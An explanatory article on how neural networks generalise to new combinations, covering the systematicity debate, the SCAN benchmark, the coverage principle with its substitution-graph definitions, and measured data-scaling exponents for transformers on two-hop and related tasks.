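# How neural networks generalise to new combinations: pattern coverage, algebraic properties and shared operators

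## Compositional tasks and why a correct answer does not reveal its mechanism

Compositional generalisation is the ability to give correct answers on new combinations of parts when each part appeared somewhere in training. For example, a person who knows that Alice's son is Bob and that Bob works at the harbour can say where Alice's son works without having met the question before. Neural networks sometimes manage this and sometimes fail badly. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about what a success proves, largely because quite different processes inside a network can produce the same correct answer.

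### The two-hop task

Researchers call the question about Alice's son a two-hop task, because its answer takes two steps. One step leads from Alice and the relation "son" to Bob, and the next leads from Bob and the relation "workplace" to the harbour. Each single-step fact, such as "Alice's son is Bob", is an atomic fact. Bob appears in neither the question nor the answer, and he is the bridge entity. Write x1 for Alice, x2 for "son", x3 for "workplace" and t for the answer, and the task has the form

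t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

Here f1 and f2 are the primitive functions, the basic operations that the task chains together, and b = f1(x1, x2) is the intermediate state. In the Alice example, both functions look up a relation of a person, but in other tasks they could differ, with one adding numbers and the other looking up values in an arbitrary table.

Most experiments use meaningless symbols instead of people, so that the network has no outside knowledge to draw on. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) built a typical one from 50 symbols and two tables, f1 and f2, which they filled in at random with an output for every pair of symbols. Each input is three symbols and each output is one, so there are 125,000 possible inputs. They marked 70% of the entries in each table as "seen" and drew the training set from the roughly 61,000 inputs that use only seen entries. In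 some runs, the training set had 10,000 examples.

They then measured accuracy on two kinds of held-out input. An in-distribution input is a new combination of steps that each appeared in some training combination. An out-of-distribution input includes at least one step that appeared in no training combination. Other papers sometimes define these terms differently. With 50 possible outputs, random guessing gives 2% accuracy.

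### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and each token occupies a position. At each position the network holds a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and another operation transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the answer.

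Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. In a standard transformer, every layer has its own weights, so an operation learned in layer 2 is not automatically available in layer 6.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many passes through the training set until the correct outputs become probable. A large enough network can memorise every training example, so researchers test it on examples they held out of training. Accuracy on these held-out examples sometimes stays low long after the network has fitted its training data and then climbs, a pattern known as grokking. A failed test may therefore only mean that the experimenters stopped training too early.

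A transformer can attempt a two-hop task by implicit reasoning or by chain of thought. In implicit reasoning, it produces the answer in one forward pass, a single trip through the layers, without writing anything in between. With chain of thought, it first writes the intermediate steps, "Bob" and then "the harbour", and each written token becomes input for the next.

In implicit reasoning, the network does not output the bridge entity, Bob, so researchers look for it in the network's internal vectors. The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer. If "Bob" gets a high score, the network has probably computed the bridge entity. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the network has not computed it. Chang and colleagues trained one network only on complete two-hop examples. It learned the task, but the lens did not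 find the intermediate state. In a second run they added all 2,500 first-step examples, (x1, x2) with output b, and the state became readable from layer 3 onwards. The second run also used the same function for both steps, so the added examples may not fully explain the difference.

Causal tracing goes further by intervening on the network. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies a vector at one layer and position from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the network was using what that vector encodes.

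### The systematicity debate

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections. They started from a property they called systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker has this gap. They concluded that thoughts, like sentences, are made of parts, and that mental processes operate on those parts. They argued that nothing in the design of a connectionist network guarantees systematicity.

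Fodor and Pylyshyn did not claim that a network could never behave systematically, though later work often missed this. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) illustrate the point in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store the four as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker has all four and no others.

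*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a machine can compute over symbols such as "John", "Mary" and "loves" without any systematic relation between the thoughts it can represent. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that someone could build a symbolic system with such gaps, but say it would need special rules to create them.

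Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the argument into a modern experiment in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their synthetic data set, SCAN, consists of 20,910 commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice", each paired with its correct sequence of actions. They trained small recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one word at a time. When a random 80% of the commands were used for training, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best network got 20.8% right. In another experiment, the training set included every kind of command for "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" only on its own. The best score on commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%.

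The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action for "turn left" also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the training set showed how it combines with other actions, while the action for "jump" occurred only with the bare command. In a typical run, all 45 errors were conjunctions in which one half was plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who had grasped the rule would be unlikely to make that mistake.

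The 99.8% is also weak evidence. Lake and Baroni found that a training set of only 2% of the commands contained every conjunction-free command that occurred in the test set, each about eight times on average. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues therefore suspect, in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), that the random split tests only what Robert Hadley in 1994 called weak systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of words that each occurred in the same grammatical position in training. Strong systematicity is the ability to handle words in positions they never occupied in training. The "jump" experiment is meant to test the strong kind, but *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputes that SCAN necessarily tests it, and Vegner and colleagues note that simple modelling tricks can produce a good score.

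Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, responded to the muddle by splitting compositional behaviour into five tests:

- systematicity: recombining known parts and rules
- productivity: handling sequences longer than those in training
- substitutivity: giving the same output when a synonym replaces a word
- localism: working out the smaller parts of an expression before the larger ones
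- overgeneralisation: applying a rule even to its exceptions during training

"Compositionality Decomposed" (Hupkes et al., 2020) uses an artificial task in which the network carries out string edits such as "reverse" and "repeat", because a high score on natural text could come from heuristics or memorisation. The paper also argues that any model that gets an unseen sequence right must have recombined learned parts by some rule, so the important question is whether its parts and rules are the ones that generated the data. Much later work takes up this point.

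The debate continues. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages and presented the result as an answer to the 1988 challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas criticised the paper, finding that the model struggled with rules only slightly outside its training range and behaved unsystematically on many problems within it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more hopeful, concluding that a gap to human compositionality remains but is smaller than ever before. The two sides are partly judging different things, since one asks for an explanation and the other mostly measures behaviour.

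Psychologists know this problem from animal research. Vegner and colleagues describe a task in which an animal must match a pair of identical shapes with another identical pair. Some animals solved this apparent test of the concept "same" by responding to how varied the items were, without grasping the relation.

### Three routes to one answer

The same ambiguity arises in a task small enough to check by hand. The inputs are three digits, and f1 and f2 both add two digits and keep the last digit of the sum. The held-out input is (2, 5, 4). The correct answer is 1, because 2 + 5 = 7 and 7 + 4 = 11. The table shows three ways to reach this answer from different training examples.

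| Route | Relevant training examples | How the answer follows |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping fragments | (2, 5, 1) → 8 and (3, 4, 1) → 8; (2, 5, 6) → 3 and (3, 4, 6) → 3; (3, 4, 4) → 1 | "2, 5" and "3, 4" gave equal outputs in both contexts they share, so "2, 5" can replace "3, 4" in the last example |
| Commutativity | (5, 2, 4) → 1 | The order of the first two digits never matters, a regularity the network picked up from other pairs |
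| Reusing an operation | (1, 1, 5) → 7; (3, 4, 4) → 1 | The second steps here are 2 + 5 and 7 + 4; one learned adding operation, applied at both steps, gives 7 and then 1 |

All seven examples can be in one training set, and a network that answers 1 might have used any of these three routes. More test inputs of the same kind would not show which one it used, because all three routes give the same answers on them. An experimenter can tell the routes apart only by removing something that one of them depends on, which is the idea behind the diagnostics that Chang and colleagues propose.

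Their taxonomy has three types of generalisation. In pattern matching, a network treats two fragments as interchangeable because they gave the same output in the training contexts they share. It can reliably generalise only to inputs that such swaps connect to the training data, a region called coverage. Property-based generalisation relies on a property of a primitive function that holds for all its inputs, such as commutativity or one argument never affecting the output. Shared-operator generalisation applies one learned operation at several positions or steps. The standard example is a recurrent network, which uses the same weights at every word. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, called pattern matching "structure-based" generalisation. A later version renamed it "functional equivalence-based generalization (pattern matching)" and kept the other two names.

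Hupkes and colleagues classified generalisation by what an observer can measure, as did Lake and Baroni when they contrasted "mix-and-match" success with systematic success. Chang and colleagues classify it by the mechanism that produces the behaviour. They call their taxonomy preliminary in both versions of the paper, do not consider it complete, and expect most real tasks to mix the types. Their main experiments address only one of the three mechanisms, swapping fragments, because randomly filled tables have no algebraic property to exploit and separate tables for f1 and f2 leave no common operation to reuse. For the other two mechanisms, they cite other groups' results as illustrations.

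## Functional equivalence and coverage

Chang and colleagues made pattern matching precise by defining functional k-equivalence, the substitution graph and k-coverage. The definitions apply to tasks in which every input has the same number of tokens and exactly one correct output token, as in the two-hop task.

### The definitions

A fragment consists of the tokens at some chosen positions in an input, and its context consists of the tokens at the other positions. In the two-hop task, the pair (x1, x2) is a fragment with context x3, and x3 is a fragment with context (x1, x2). The pair (x1, x3) is also a fragment, because a fragment's tokens need not be adjacent.

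Two fragments share a context when each appears in that context in the training set. They are functionally k-equivalent when they share at least k contexts and the outputs match in every context they share. The analyst chooses k, which sets how much evidence is enough.

In symbols, let D be the set of training inputs and f the function that gives the correct output. Choose a set of positions I, and write [α, c] for the input with fragment α at those positions and context c at the others. The contexts that fragments α and β share are

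C(α, β) = {c : [α, c] ∈ D and [β, c] ∈ D}

The two fragments are functionally k-equivalent at I if C(α, β) has at least k members and f([α, c]) = f([β, c]) for every c in that set.

The substitution graph has a node for every possible input, whether or not the training set contains it. An edge joins two inputs x and x′ if, for some set of positions I, they have the same tokens outside I and functionally k-equivalent fragments at I.

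The k-coverage of D is the set of all inputs that some chain of edges connects to a training input:

Coverₖ(D) = {x : a path in the substitution graph joins x to some input in D}

Training inputs always belong to coverage. Raising k can only remove edges, so coverage never grows as k rises.

The coverage principle follows from these definitions. If a learner fits its training data and generalises only through functional k-equivalence, the data place no constraint on its answers to inputs outside k-coverage, though it may still guess correctly. The principle does not guarantee correct answers inside coverage either, because a learner might fail to pick up an equivalence that the data support. To work out how much data a task needs, Chang and colleagues therefore also assume that the learner treats functionally equivalent fragments as interchangeable and follows chains of swaps.

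### A worked example

Take a two-hop task and a training set of three examples, in which different letters stand for different tokens:

- (a, b, u) → p
- (c, d, u) → p
- (a, b, v) → q

The unseen input is (c, d, v). At k = 1, the fragments (a, b) and (c, d) are functionally 1-equivalent at positions 1 and 2, because both gave the output p in their one shared context, u. This puts an edge between (a, b, v) and (c, d, v), so (c, d, v) lies inside 1-coverage because (a, b, v) is a training input. A learner that replaces (c, d) with (a, b) answers q, the output for (a, b, v).

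There is also an edge between (a, b, w) and (c, d, w) for any other token w. Neither is a training input, so both stay outside coverage despite the edge.

At k = 2, one shared context is not enough, and no two fragments in this training set share two, whichever positions are chosen. The tokens u and v at position 3, for example, share only the context (a, b), and their outputs there differ. The graph therefore has no edges, and 2-coverage consists of only the three training inputs.

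Small changes to the training set can reverse these results for (c, d, v):

| Training set | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The three examples | inside | outside |
| The three, plus (a, b, w) → r and (c, d, w) → r | inside | inside |
| The three, plus (a, b, w) → r and (c, d, w) → s | outside | outside |
| The three, without (a, b, u) → p | outside | outside |

In the third row, the extra data remove (c, d, v) from 1-coverage, because (a, b) and (c, d) now give different outputs in one of the contexts they share.

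A path can also have several edges. If we add (c, d, w) → r and (e, g, w) → r to the original three examples, (e, g) is 1-equivalent to (c, d), which is 1-equivalent to (a, b), even though (e, g) and (a, b) share no context. The input (e, g, v) therefore connects to (c, d, v) and from there to (a, b, v), and the learner again predicts q.

### Accidental agreement

The example doesn't show why (a, b) and (c, d) gave the same output with u. Perhaps f1 maps both pairs to the same intermediate state, in which case q is the right answer for (c, d, v). But they may have different intermediate states, m and m′, and f2 may happen to give p for both (m, u) and (m′, u). The right answer is then f2(m′, v), which is probably not q. If f2 is a table filled at random from n tokens, two different states give the same output in any one context with probability 1/n, and in all k given contexts with probability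 1/nᵏ.

With 50 tokens, 1/n is only 2%, but there are many pairs of fragments to get wrong. In the 10,000-example training set that Chang and colleagues drew from their 50-symbol task, about 1,750 first-step pairs count as seen, which makes about 1.5 million pairs of fragments. Each of the roughly 61,000 eligible inputs has a 16% chance of being in the training set, so the two inputs needed for a shared context are both there about 2.7% of the time. Two fragments with the same state could share any of about 35 contexts, but two with different states could share only about 24, because the second step has to count as seen for both.

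A rough calculation from these figures gives the number of functionally k-equivalent pairs to expect:

| k | Pairs with the same intermediate state | Pairs with different states (accidents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 7,300 | 70 |
| 3 | 2,000 | fewer than 1 |

At k = 1, about a third of the equivalences are false. Chains make this worse, because one false link joins all the fragments reachable on either side of it. With about twelve false links per fragment, paths would connect fragments from every intermediate state. Taken literally, 1-coverage would then include many inputs whose second step never appeared in training. Chang and colleagues class such inputs, which belong to their out-of-distribution test set, as uncovered, but at k = 1 this is true only if accidental equivalences are ignored.

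Their program for computing coverage deals with part of the problem. In the first version of the paper, it records the outputs of every fragment in every context, groups fragments that are functionally k-equivalent, and builds the graph on only the training and test inputs, because the full graph would be too large. It adds an edge between two inputs only if their correct outputs match, which blocks most swaps that would produce a wrong answer. But this check uses the correct answers to the test inputs, which a learner does not have, and it allows the one false swap in 50 whose answer happens to be right.

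The theory treats accidents differently in the two versions of the paper. In the first, Chang and colleagues argue that accidents are negligible for k ≥ 2 because the probability for each pair of fragments is so low. But with 1.5 million pairs, that probability still yields the 70 accidents in the table.

The revised version proves a lower bound on the data that some two-hop tasks need before coverage includes every in-distribution input. The proof assumes that two different intermediate states never give the same output with k or more third tokens, so fragments with different states never agree often enough to look equivalent. Chang and colleagues call this condition mild, but a random table usually violates it when k is small. Two states have a 1/n chance of agreeing on each of n third tokens, so they agree on one token on average, and about a quarter of all pairs of states agree on two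 or more. The proof still holds because it concerns only some tasks, but it does not strictly apply to the random tables in their own experiments, at least at k = 2.

Raising the evidence requirement from k = 1 to k = 3 removes nearly all the accidental equivalences in the table, but also about nine in ten of the genuine ones. Experiments must determine which k best describes a real network, and transformers do learn inputs faster when more shared contexts support them.

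### Coverage depends on the data

The training examples and the choice of k determine coverage, so a small recurrent network and a large transformer trained on the same examples have the same coverage for a given k. An experimenter can compute it before training a network. If a learner that relies on pattern matching fails on an uncovered input, making it larger will not help, but one more training example might. The learner affects coverage only through the choice of k, since learners may differ in how much evidence they need.

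Coverage is also stricter than the usual test for an in-distribution input, as the last row of the first table shows. The training set in that row contains only (c, d, u) → p and (a, b, v) → q. Suppose f1 maps (a, b) and (c, d) to the same state m. The unseen input (c, d, v) then passes the usual test because its first step appeared in (c, d, u) and its second step, from m and v, appeared in (a, b, v).

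But only someone who already knows f1 can see this. The two fragments share no context, so the training data contain no evidence that they lead to the same state, and (c, d, v) lies outside coverage for every k. A learner confined to pattern matching can only guess on such inputs, so a network that reliably gets them right must be using something other than pattern matching.

Covered inputs that fail the usual test are less of a worry. In a two-hop task with random tables, every covered input also passes that test, barring coincidences, because a genuine swap of (a, b) for (c, d) requires that (c, d) appeared in training and that the shared state appeared with the third token.

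### Evidence stays at its positions

Equivalence is defined at specific positions I. If (a, b) and (c, d) are equivalent at positions 1 and 2, (x, a, b) and (x, c, d) do not necessarily have the same output, because the pairs are now at positions 2 and 3, where their tokens play different roles. Shared contexts are also counted separately for each set of positions, so one at positions 1 and 2 and another at positions 2 and 3 do not count as two.

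The effect is clearest when both steps use the same operation, as in the earlier digit-adding task. Suppose training has established that (7, 4) and (6, 5) are interchangeable at positions 1 and 2. For the input (3, 4, 4), the first step gives 7 and the second adds 7 and 4. The equivalence of (7, 4) and (6, 5) doesn't help here, because the 7 is an intermediate result and the input contains no fragment (7, 4) to swap. For a pattern matcher, 7 + 4 in the first step and 7 + 4 in the second are unrelated facts, and the data must support each separately. A learner that recognised them as the same sum would be reusing an operation, which is shared-operator generalisation.

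### Substitution in linguistics

In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed a version of this idea, using the contexts in which expressions can replace one another as a guide to the structure of a language. Clark and Eyraud (2007) formalised this in *Polynomial Identification in the Limit of Substitutable Context-free Languages*. They define a context as the text before and after an expression, wherever in a sentence the expression occurs, so evidence is not tied to fixed positions as it is for Chang and colleagues.

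Clark and Eyraud point out that informal accounts of Harris's idea do not distinguish between expressions that occur in all the same contexts and expressions that share only some. A learner needs to know about all contexts to draw conclusions about the language, but a finite sample can only show some of them. The threshold k partly compensates for this by requiring expressions to share more of the contexts in the sample. Clark and Eyraud instead consider only "substitutable" languages, in which any two strings that share one context share all their contexts, so a single shared context is enough to show that two strings occur in all the same contexts.

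Their learning algorithm also builds a substitution graph, but its nodes are all the substrings in the sample, and an edge joins two substrings that share a context. Each connected group of substrings becomes a category in a grammar. They proved that the algorithm learns every substitutable language that a context-free grammar can describe, meaning a grammar whose rules expand a category in the same way whatever surrounds it. As it processes more sentences, the algorithm eventually settles on a correct grammar, and it never generates a string from outside the language. The algorithm receives only correct sentences, so no example can show that a swap is wrong, whereas a mismatch rules out equivalence for Chang and colleagues.

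As a result, the algorithm can fail on languages that are not substitutable. One of Clark and Eyraud's examples is the language that contains only the strings a and aa. Both are complete strings, so they share the empty context, and the algorithm lets aa replace a anywhere. It then also generates aaa, aaaa and so on. Another example is the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It contains aabb and aaabbb, so a and aab share a context, with a before them and bb after. But replacing the second a of aaabbb with aab gives aaababbb, which is not in the language. Adding a marker c between the a's and the b's makes the language substitutable.

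Clark and Eyraud also tried the algorithm on English. Noam Chomsky had argued that children almost never hear questions such as "Is the man who is eating hungry?" and yet form them correctly, and nativists took this as evidence for innate knowledge of grammar. Clark and Eyraud wrote a tiny artificial training set that contained no questions of this type. In it, "the man" shared a context with "the man who is hungry", and "hungry" shared one with "ordering dinner". Substituting the second phrase of each pair for the first in "is the man hungry?" gives "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?". The learned grammar generated the correct form but not the incorrect one. In coverage terms, the new question is two edges away from a training sentence, and one shared context is enough for each edge. Clark and Eyraud did not present the data as a realistic sample of what children hear.

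Yoshinaka's *Identification in the Limit of k, l-Substitutable Context-Free Languages* later extended the approach to a family of languages in which a shared context justifies a swap only where the k symbols before the fragment and the l symbols after it are also the same. Here k is the number of neighbouring symbols, not the number of shared contexts.

### Swapping fragments to make training data

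Jacob Andreas's *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (2019) applies the same inference to a neural network's training data and leaves the network unchanged. When two fragments occur in a common environment, the method takes this as evidence that they belong to the same category, and creates new training examples by swapping one for the other elsewhere. The fragments may have gaps. For example, if "picks … up" and "puts … down" occur in the same surroundings, the method puts one wherever the other appears. It is not meant to recover the full grammar of the data.

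The method requires only one common environment, so in effect it sets k = 1. Given the three training examples in the worked example, it would add (c, d, v) → q, whose input was already inside 1-coverage. Once this is in the training set, (a, b) and (c, d) share two contexts and count as 2-equivalent, although the second shared context was inferred from the first. If the first agreement was an accident, the new example has a wrong label but appears to confirm that the two pairs are equivalent. Chang and colleagues say that this kind of augmentation helps networks to generalise because it implicitly expands coverage. On their definitions, its main effect is to increase the number of shared contexts behind swaps that the data already weakly supported.

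Accidental swaps are also a practical problem. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Math Word Problem Solving* (2022) adapts Andreas's method to arithmetic word problems. Its rule treats "how many" and "there are" as alternatives because both occur with "peaches", though swapping them could turn a question into a statement. According to the paper, such simple patterns find wrong fragments and produce illogical substitutions. The method therefore generates new problems over several rounds and uses a ranking model to judge their quality.

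In *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025), a trained model chooses which span of a sentence to remove and which span to replace it with. It favours replacements that form unfamiliar combinations with the surrounding words, but it can only choose spans from the same equivalence class as the one removed.

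## What trained networks achieve inside coverage

Coverage describes what an ideal pattern matcher could work out from a training set. Chang and colleagues trained networks on random tables to see how closely they match this ideal, and published their first results in 2025. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) then gave a sharper theorem in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

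### Networks trained on random tables

The networks used the architecture of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but each was trained from random weights on only the synthetic task. The standard network had 8 layers and 96 million parameters. A smaller one had 4 layers and 68 million, and the largest had 48 layers and 1.5 billion.

The basic data set is the 50-token one described earlier, with about 61,000 eligible inputs. Chang and colleagues also used token sets of up to 200, and they added three tasks to the two-hop one:

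- two-hop: t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)
- parallel two-hop: t = f3(f1(x1, x2), f2(x3, x4))
- three-hop: t = f3(f2(f1(x1, x2), x3), x4)
- non-tree: t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x2, x3), in which x2 enters both steps

Because the tables are random and separate, a network has little to use except swapping fragments. Even a rule such as commutativity would hold for only about one in 50 pairs of tokens.

The random tables also limit what the out-of-distribution test can show. Accuracy on those inputs stayed at about 2%, the level of random guessing, however long training lasted. This confirms that the tables leak no information about unseen entries, but almost any learner would have done as badly. If the pair (x1, x2) never appeared in training, nothing in the data determines its table entry, so even a person who understood the two-step structure perfectly would have to guess.

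A harder test of the theory would use in-distribution inputs outside coverage, where a pure pattern matcher must guess but another kind of learner might succeed. The experiments contain almost no such inputs, because 5,000 training examples are enough to bring every in-distribution test input inside 1-coverage, and networks need about 20,000 examples to generalise well under ordinary training.

### Inputs with more evidence are learned sooner

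A rough calculation shows why 5,000 of the 61,000 eligible inputs are enough for 1-coverage. In a training set of that size, two fragments with the same intermediate state have about a 21% chance of appearing with the same third token at least once. Each fragment has about 34 possible partners, so it shares a third token with about seven of them, and chains of swaps then connect nearly all the fragments with the same state. If a network needed only one shared context to treat two fragments as equivalent, 5,000 examples would give perfect accuracy on the in-distribution test.

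Real networks need more examples. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy 100 epochs (passes through the training set) after each network had fitted its training data. On the two-hop task, the networks jumped from failure to nearly complete success at around 20,000 examples.

With 10,000 examples, a network generalises only after much longer training, and to some inputs much later than others. Chang and colleagues gave each test input a k-cutoff, the largest k at which it lies inside k-coverage. An input with a k-cutoff of 3 is inside 3-coverage but outside 4-coverage. They tracked accuracy for each k-cutoff over 50,000 epochs. The network generalised early to inputs with high k-cutoffs, which have strong evidence, but accuracy on those with the weakest evidence lagged even after extensive training.

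The k-cutoffs in this experiment ran from 1 to 5. At 10,000 examples, a fragment averages about two partners at k = 3 but only half a partner at k = 4, so most inputs have no evidence beyond about k = 3. The two smallest groups held only 74 and 31 of the 2,000 test inputs, so their accuracies are imprecise.

This result supports the idea that shared contexts drive generalisation, but it is a correlation. A fragment that occurs in only two training examples can share at most two contexts, so inputs with weak evidence also tend to contain rare fragments. A network might learn rare fragments late because it sees them less often. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that keeps the number of occurrences constant and varies only how many contexts the fragments share.

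### What the network stores

Chang and colleagues also examined the internal vectors of the network trained on 10,000 examples. If the network treats two fragments as interchangeable, its vectors for them should be similar. Their measure of this, the intra-inter cosine gap, is the average cosine similarity between vectors with the same intermediate state minus the average between vectors with different ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

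The highest score anywhere in the network was 0.28 for inputs with a k-cutoff of 1 or 2, 0.43 for a k-cutoff of 3, 0.50 for higher cutoffs, and 0.00 for uncovered inputs. The clusters are clearly visible at the position of x2 in layer 3, where the network has processed both tokens of the first step but not yet x3. The network formed these clusters even though its training set contained only complete two-hop examples, with no intermediate states.

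Similar vectors alone don't prove that the network uses the clusters, so Chang and colleagues applied causal tracing. They patched single vectors into a clean run from a corrupted one, in which the first two tokens lead to a different intermediate state and a different answer, t*. The indirect effect measures how far one such vector moves the network towards the wrong answer:

IE = (P_patched(t*) − P_clean(t*)) / (P_corrupted(t*) − P_clean(t*))

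Here P is the probability the network assigns to t* in each run. A value near 1 means that replacing one vector has almost the same effect as replacing both input tokens, and a value near 0 means that replacing the vector has almost no effect.

The effect was strong at the x2 position in the lower layers, where the clusters are. The pattern was much the same for every k-cutoff and for token sets of 70 to 200. The clustered vectors also affected the answer in the parallel and three-hop tasks.

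So the network combines x1 and x2 into one vector early and relies on that vector for its answer. The test is less conclusive about the clusters, because the copied vector carries everything the network has stored there, possibly including which two tokens it read. A more precise test would copy in a vector from a different pair with the same intermediate state, which should leave the answer unchanged if the network uses only that state.

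### How much data full coverage needs

Coverage also predicts how much more training data is needed as the number of tokens grows. Let n be the number of tokens and N the number of training examples, and suppose for simplicity that every table entry counts as seen.

If the training set contains N of the n³ possible inputs, each input is in it with probability p = N/n³. The n² possible first-step fragments lead to n intermediate states, so about n fragments share each state. The chance that two fragments with the same state both occur in training with a particular third token is p². There are n third tokens, so the two fragments share np² contexts on average. When np² is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is about (np²)ᵏ, ignoring constant factors.

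Each fragment has about n possible partners and therefore finds about n(np²)ᵏ of them. Coverage is complete only if nearly every fragment finds at least one. Setting the expected number of partners to 1 gives

n(np²)ᵏ = 1, so p = n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k) and N = pn³ = n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

An average of one partner per fragment is not quite enough, because some fragments will have none by chance. With n² fragments to connect, the average must be a small multiple of ln n, which adds a slowly growing factor to N.

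A fragment with one partner might still be cut off from the other fragments with the same state. Chang and colleagues addressed this with known results on random intersection graphs. In such a graph, each node receives a random set of items, and an edge joins two nodes that share at least k items. Here the nodes are fragments and the items are third tokens. As the training set grows, the graph becomes connected at essentially the same point as its last isolated node gains a partner, so counting partners is enough to find that point.

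| k | Growth of N | Data needed for four times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n² | 16 times as much |
| 2 | n^2.25 | 23 times |
| 3 | n^2.33 | 25 times |
| very large | approaches n^2.5 | up to 32 times |

Quadrupling the number of tokens multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, so a pattern matcher needs a smaller share of them for training. The number of examples per table entry still rises whenever k is above 1.

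Part of this growth comes from the number of table entries to be learned, not from pattern matching. At 50 tokens, the two tables have 3,500 seen entries between them, and each example reveals one output. Any learner that must know all the entries therefore needs examples in proportion to n². Pattern matching accounts only for the amount by which the exponent exceeds 2.

### The measured exponents

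Chang and colleagues measured the data requirement as the smallest training set with which a network reached 99% accuracy on the in-distribution test within 100 epochs of fitting the training data. They measured it for sets of 50 to 200 tokens and fitted a power law. They also tested Mamba, which carries a running state along the sequence instead of using attention.

| Network | Two-hop | Parallel two-hop | Three-hop |
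|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 68 million parameters | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| GPT-2, 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| Mamba | 2.00 | not reported | not reported |

Elsewhere the paper reports 2.43 for the parallel task and 2.58 for the three-hop task, apparently for the same 96-million-parameter network, so the second decimal place means little.

All the two-hop exponents are in the predicted range, at least 2 and below 2.5. The largest network has about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its two-hop exponent is no lower. Chang and colleagues conclude that how the requirement grows depends more on the data than on the network's size or design. The conclusion held when they halved the learning rate, cut the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) to a tenth, or used a looser criterion for success.

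The measurements are too rough to show how much evidence the networks need, though. Chang and colleagues checked that three quarters of each reported data requirement was too little, so each one may be up to a third too high. Between 50 and 200 tokens, an error of that size at one end could shift the exponent by up to about 0.2. The theory's logarithmic factor also affects the slope over so short a range, making the expected value about 2.22 for k = 1, 2.30 for k = 2 and 2.40 for k = 4. The measured two-hop values for GPT-2 are consistent with all three.

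The Mamba result is even weaker. Training became unstable above 100 tokens, so the exponent was estimated over only a twofold range of sequence lengths. Over that range, the same error could shift the exponent by about 0.4.

The 100-epoch limit may also distort the slope, making the data requirement seem to grow more slowly than it really does. The networks updated their weights once for every 16,384 examples, or once per epoch if the training set was smaller. An epoch therefore has one or two updates with 20,000 examples and about 30 with 500,000. Larger token sets need more data, so their networks get more updates within the limit.

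The theorem covers only the two-hop task, but the same counting argument extends to the tasks with four input tokens. A fragment (x1, x2) now has n² possible contexts (x3, x4), and each input is in the training set with probability N/n⁴. This gives an exponent of 2.5 for k = 1 and 2.75 for k = 2. The three-hop values, between 2.50 and 2.61, fit k = 1.

The parallel values are all below 2.5, and the largest network's is 2.17. This may be noise, or the networks may need less than the definition of coverage suggests. Once a network has merged two (x3, x4) pairs that lead to the same state, it could treat them as one context and find more shared evidence for (x1, x2). The formal definition counts only contexts with identical tokens.

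### Path ambiguity

The non-tree task was much harder for every network. Suppose the fragments (x1, x2) and (x1′, x2′) lead to the same intermediate state b. The second step then computes f2(b, x2, x3) for the first fragment and f2(b, x2′, x3) for the second, which are unrelated entries in a random table. The fragments are therefore interchangeable only if x2 = x2′. Chang and colleagues call this problem path ambiguity, because x2 reaches the output by two paths.

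Far fewer swaps are possible in the non-tree task than in the two-hop task. In the two-hop task with 50 tokens, each seen fragment has about 34 others with the same intermediate state. In the non-tree task, a partner must also have the same x2. About 34 other seen fragments do, and each has a one-in-50 chance of having the same intermediate state, so a fragment has about 0.7 partners on average.

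Chang and colleagues trained networks on up to 50,000 of the 61,000 eligible inputs for the non-tree task. The standard network still failed to generalise fully within 100 epochs of fitting the data, although it had mastered the two-hop task with far fewer examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter network did not do significantly better, and Mamba failed similarly.

After 36,000 epochs, the standard network reached 96% accuracy, but it had not formed a general representation of the intermediate state. When Chang and colleagues grouped its vectors by b, the cosine gap was only 0.01, compared with 0.18 when they grouped them by b and x2. Using causal tracing, they found strong effects at the positions of both x1 and x2, whereas in the two-hop task the effects were concentrated where the clusters were. They infer that the network learned a separate version of each state for each value of x2.

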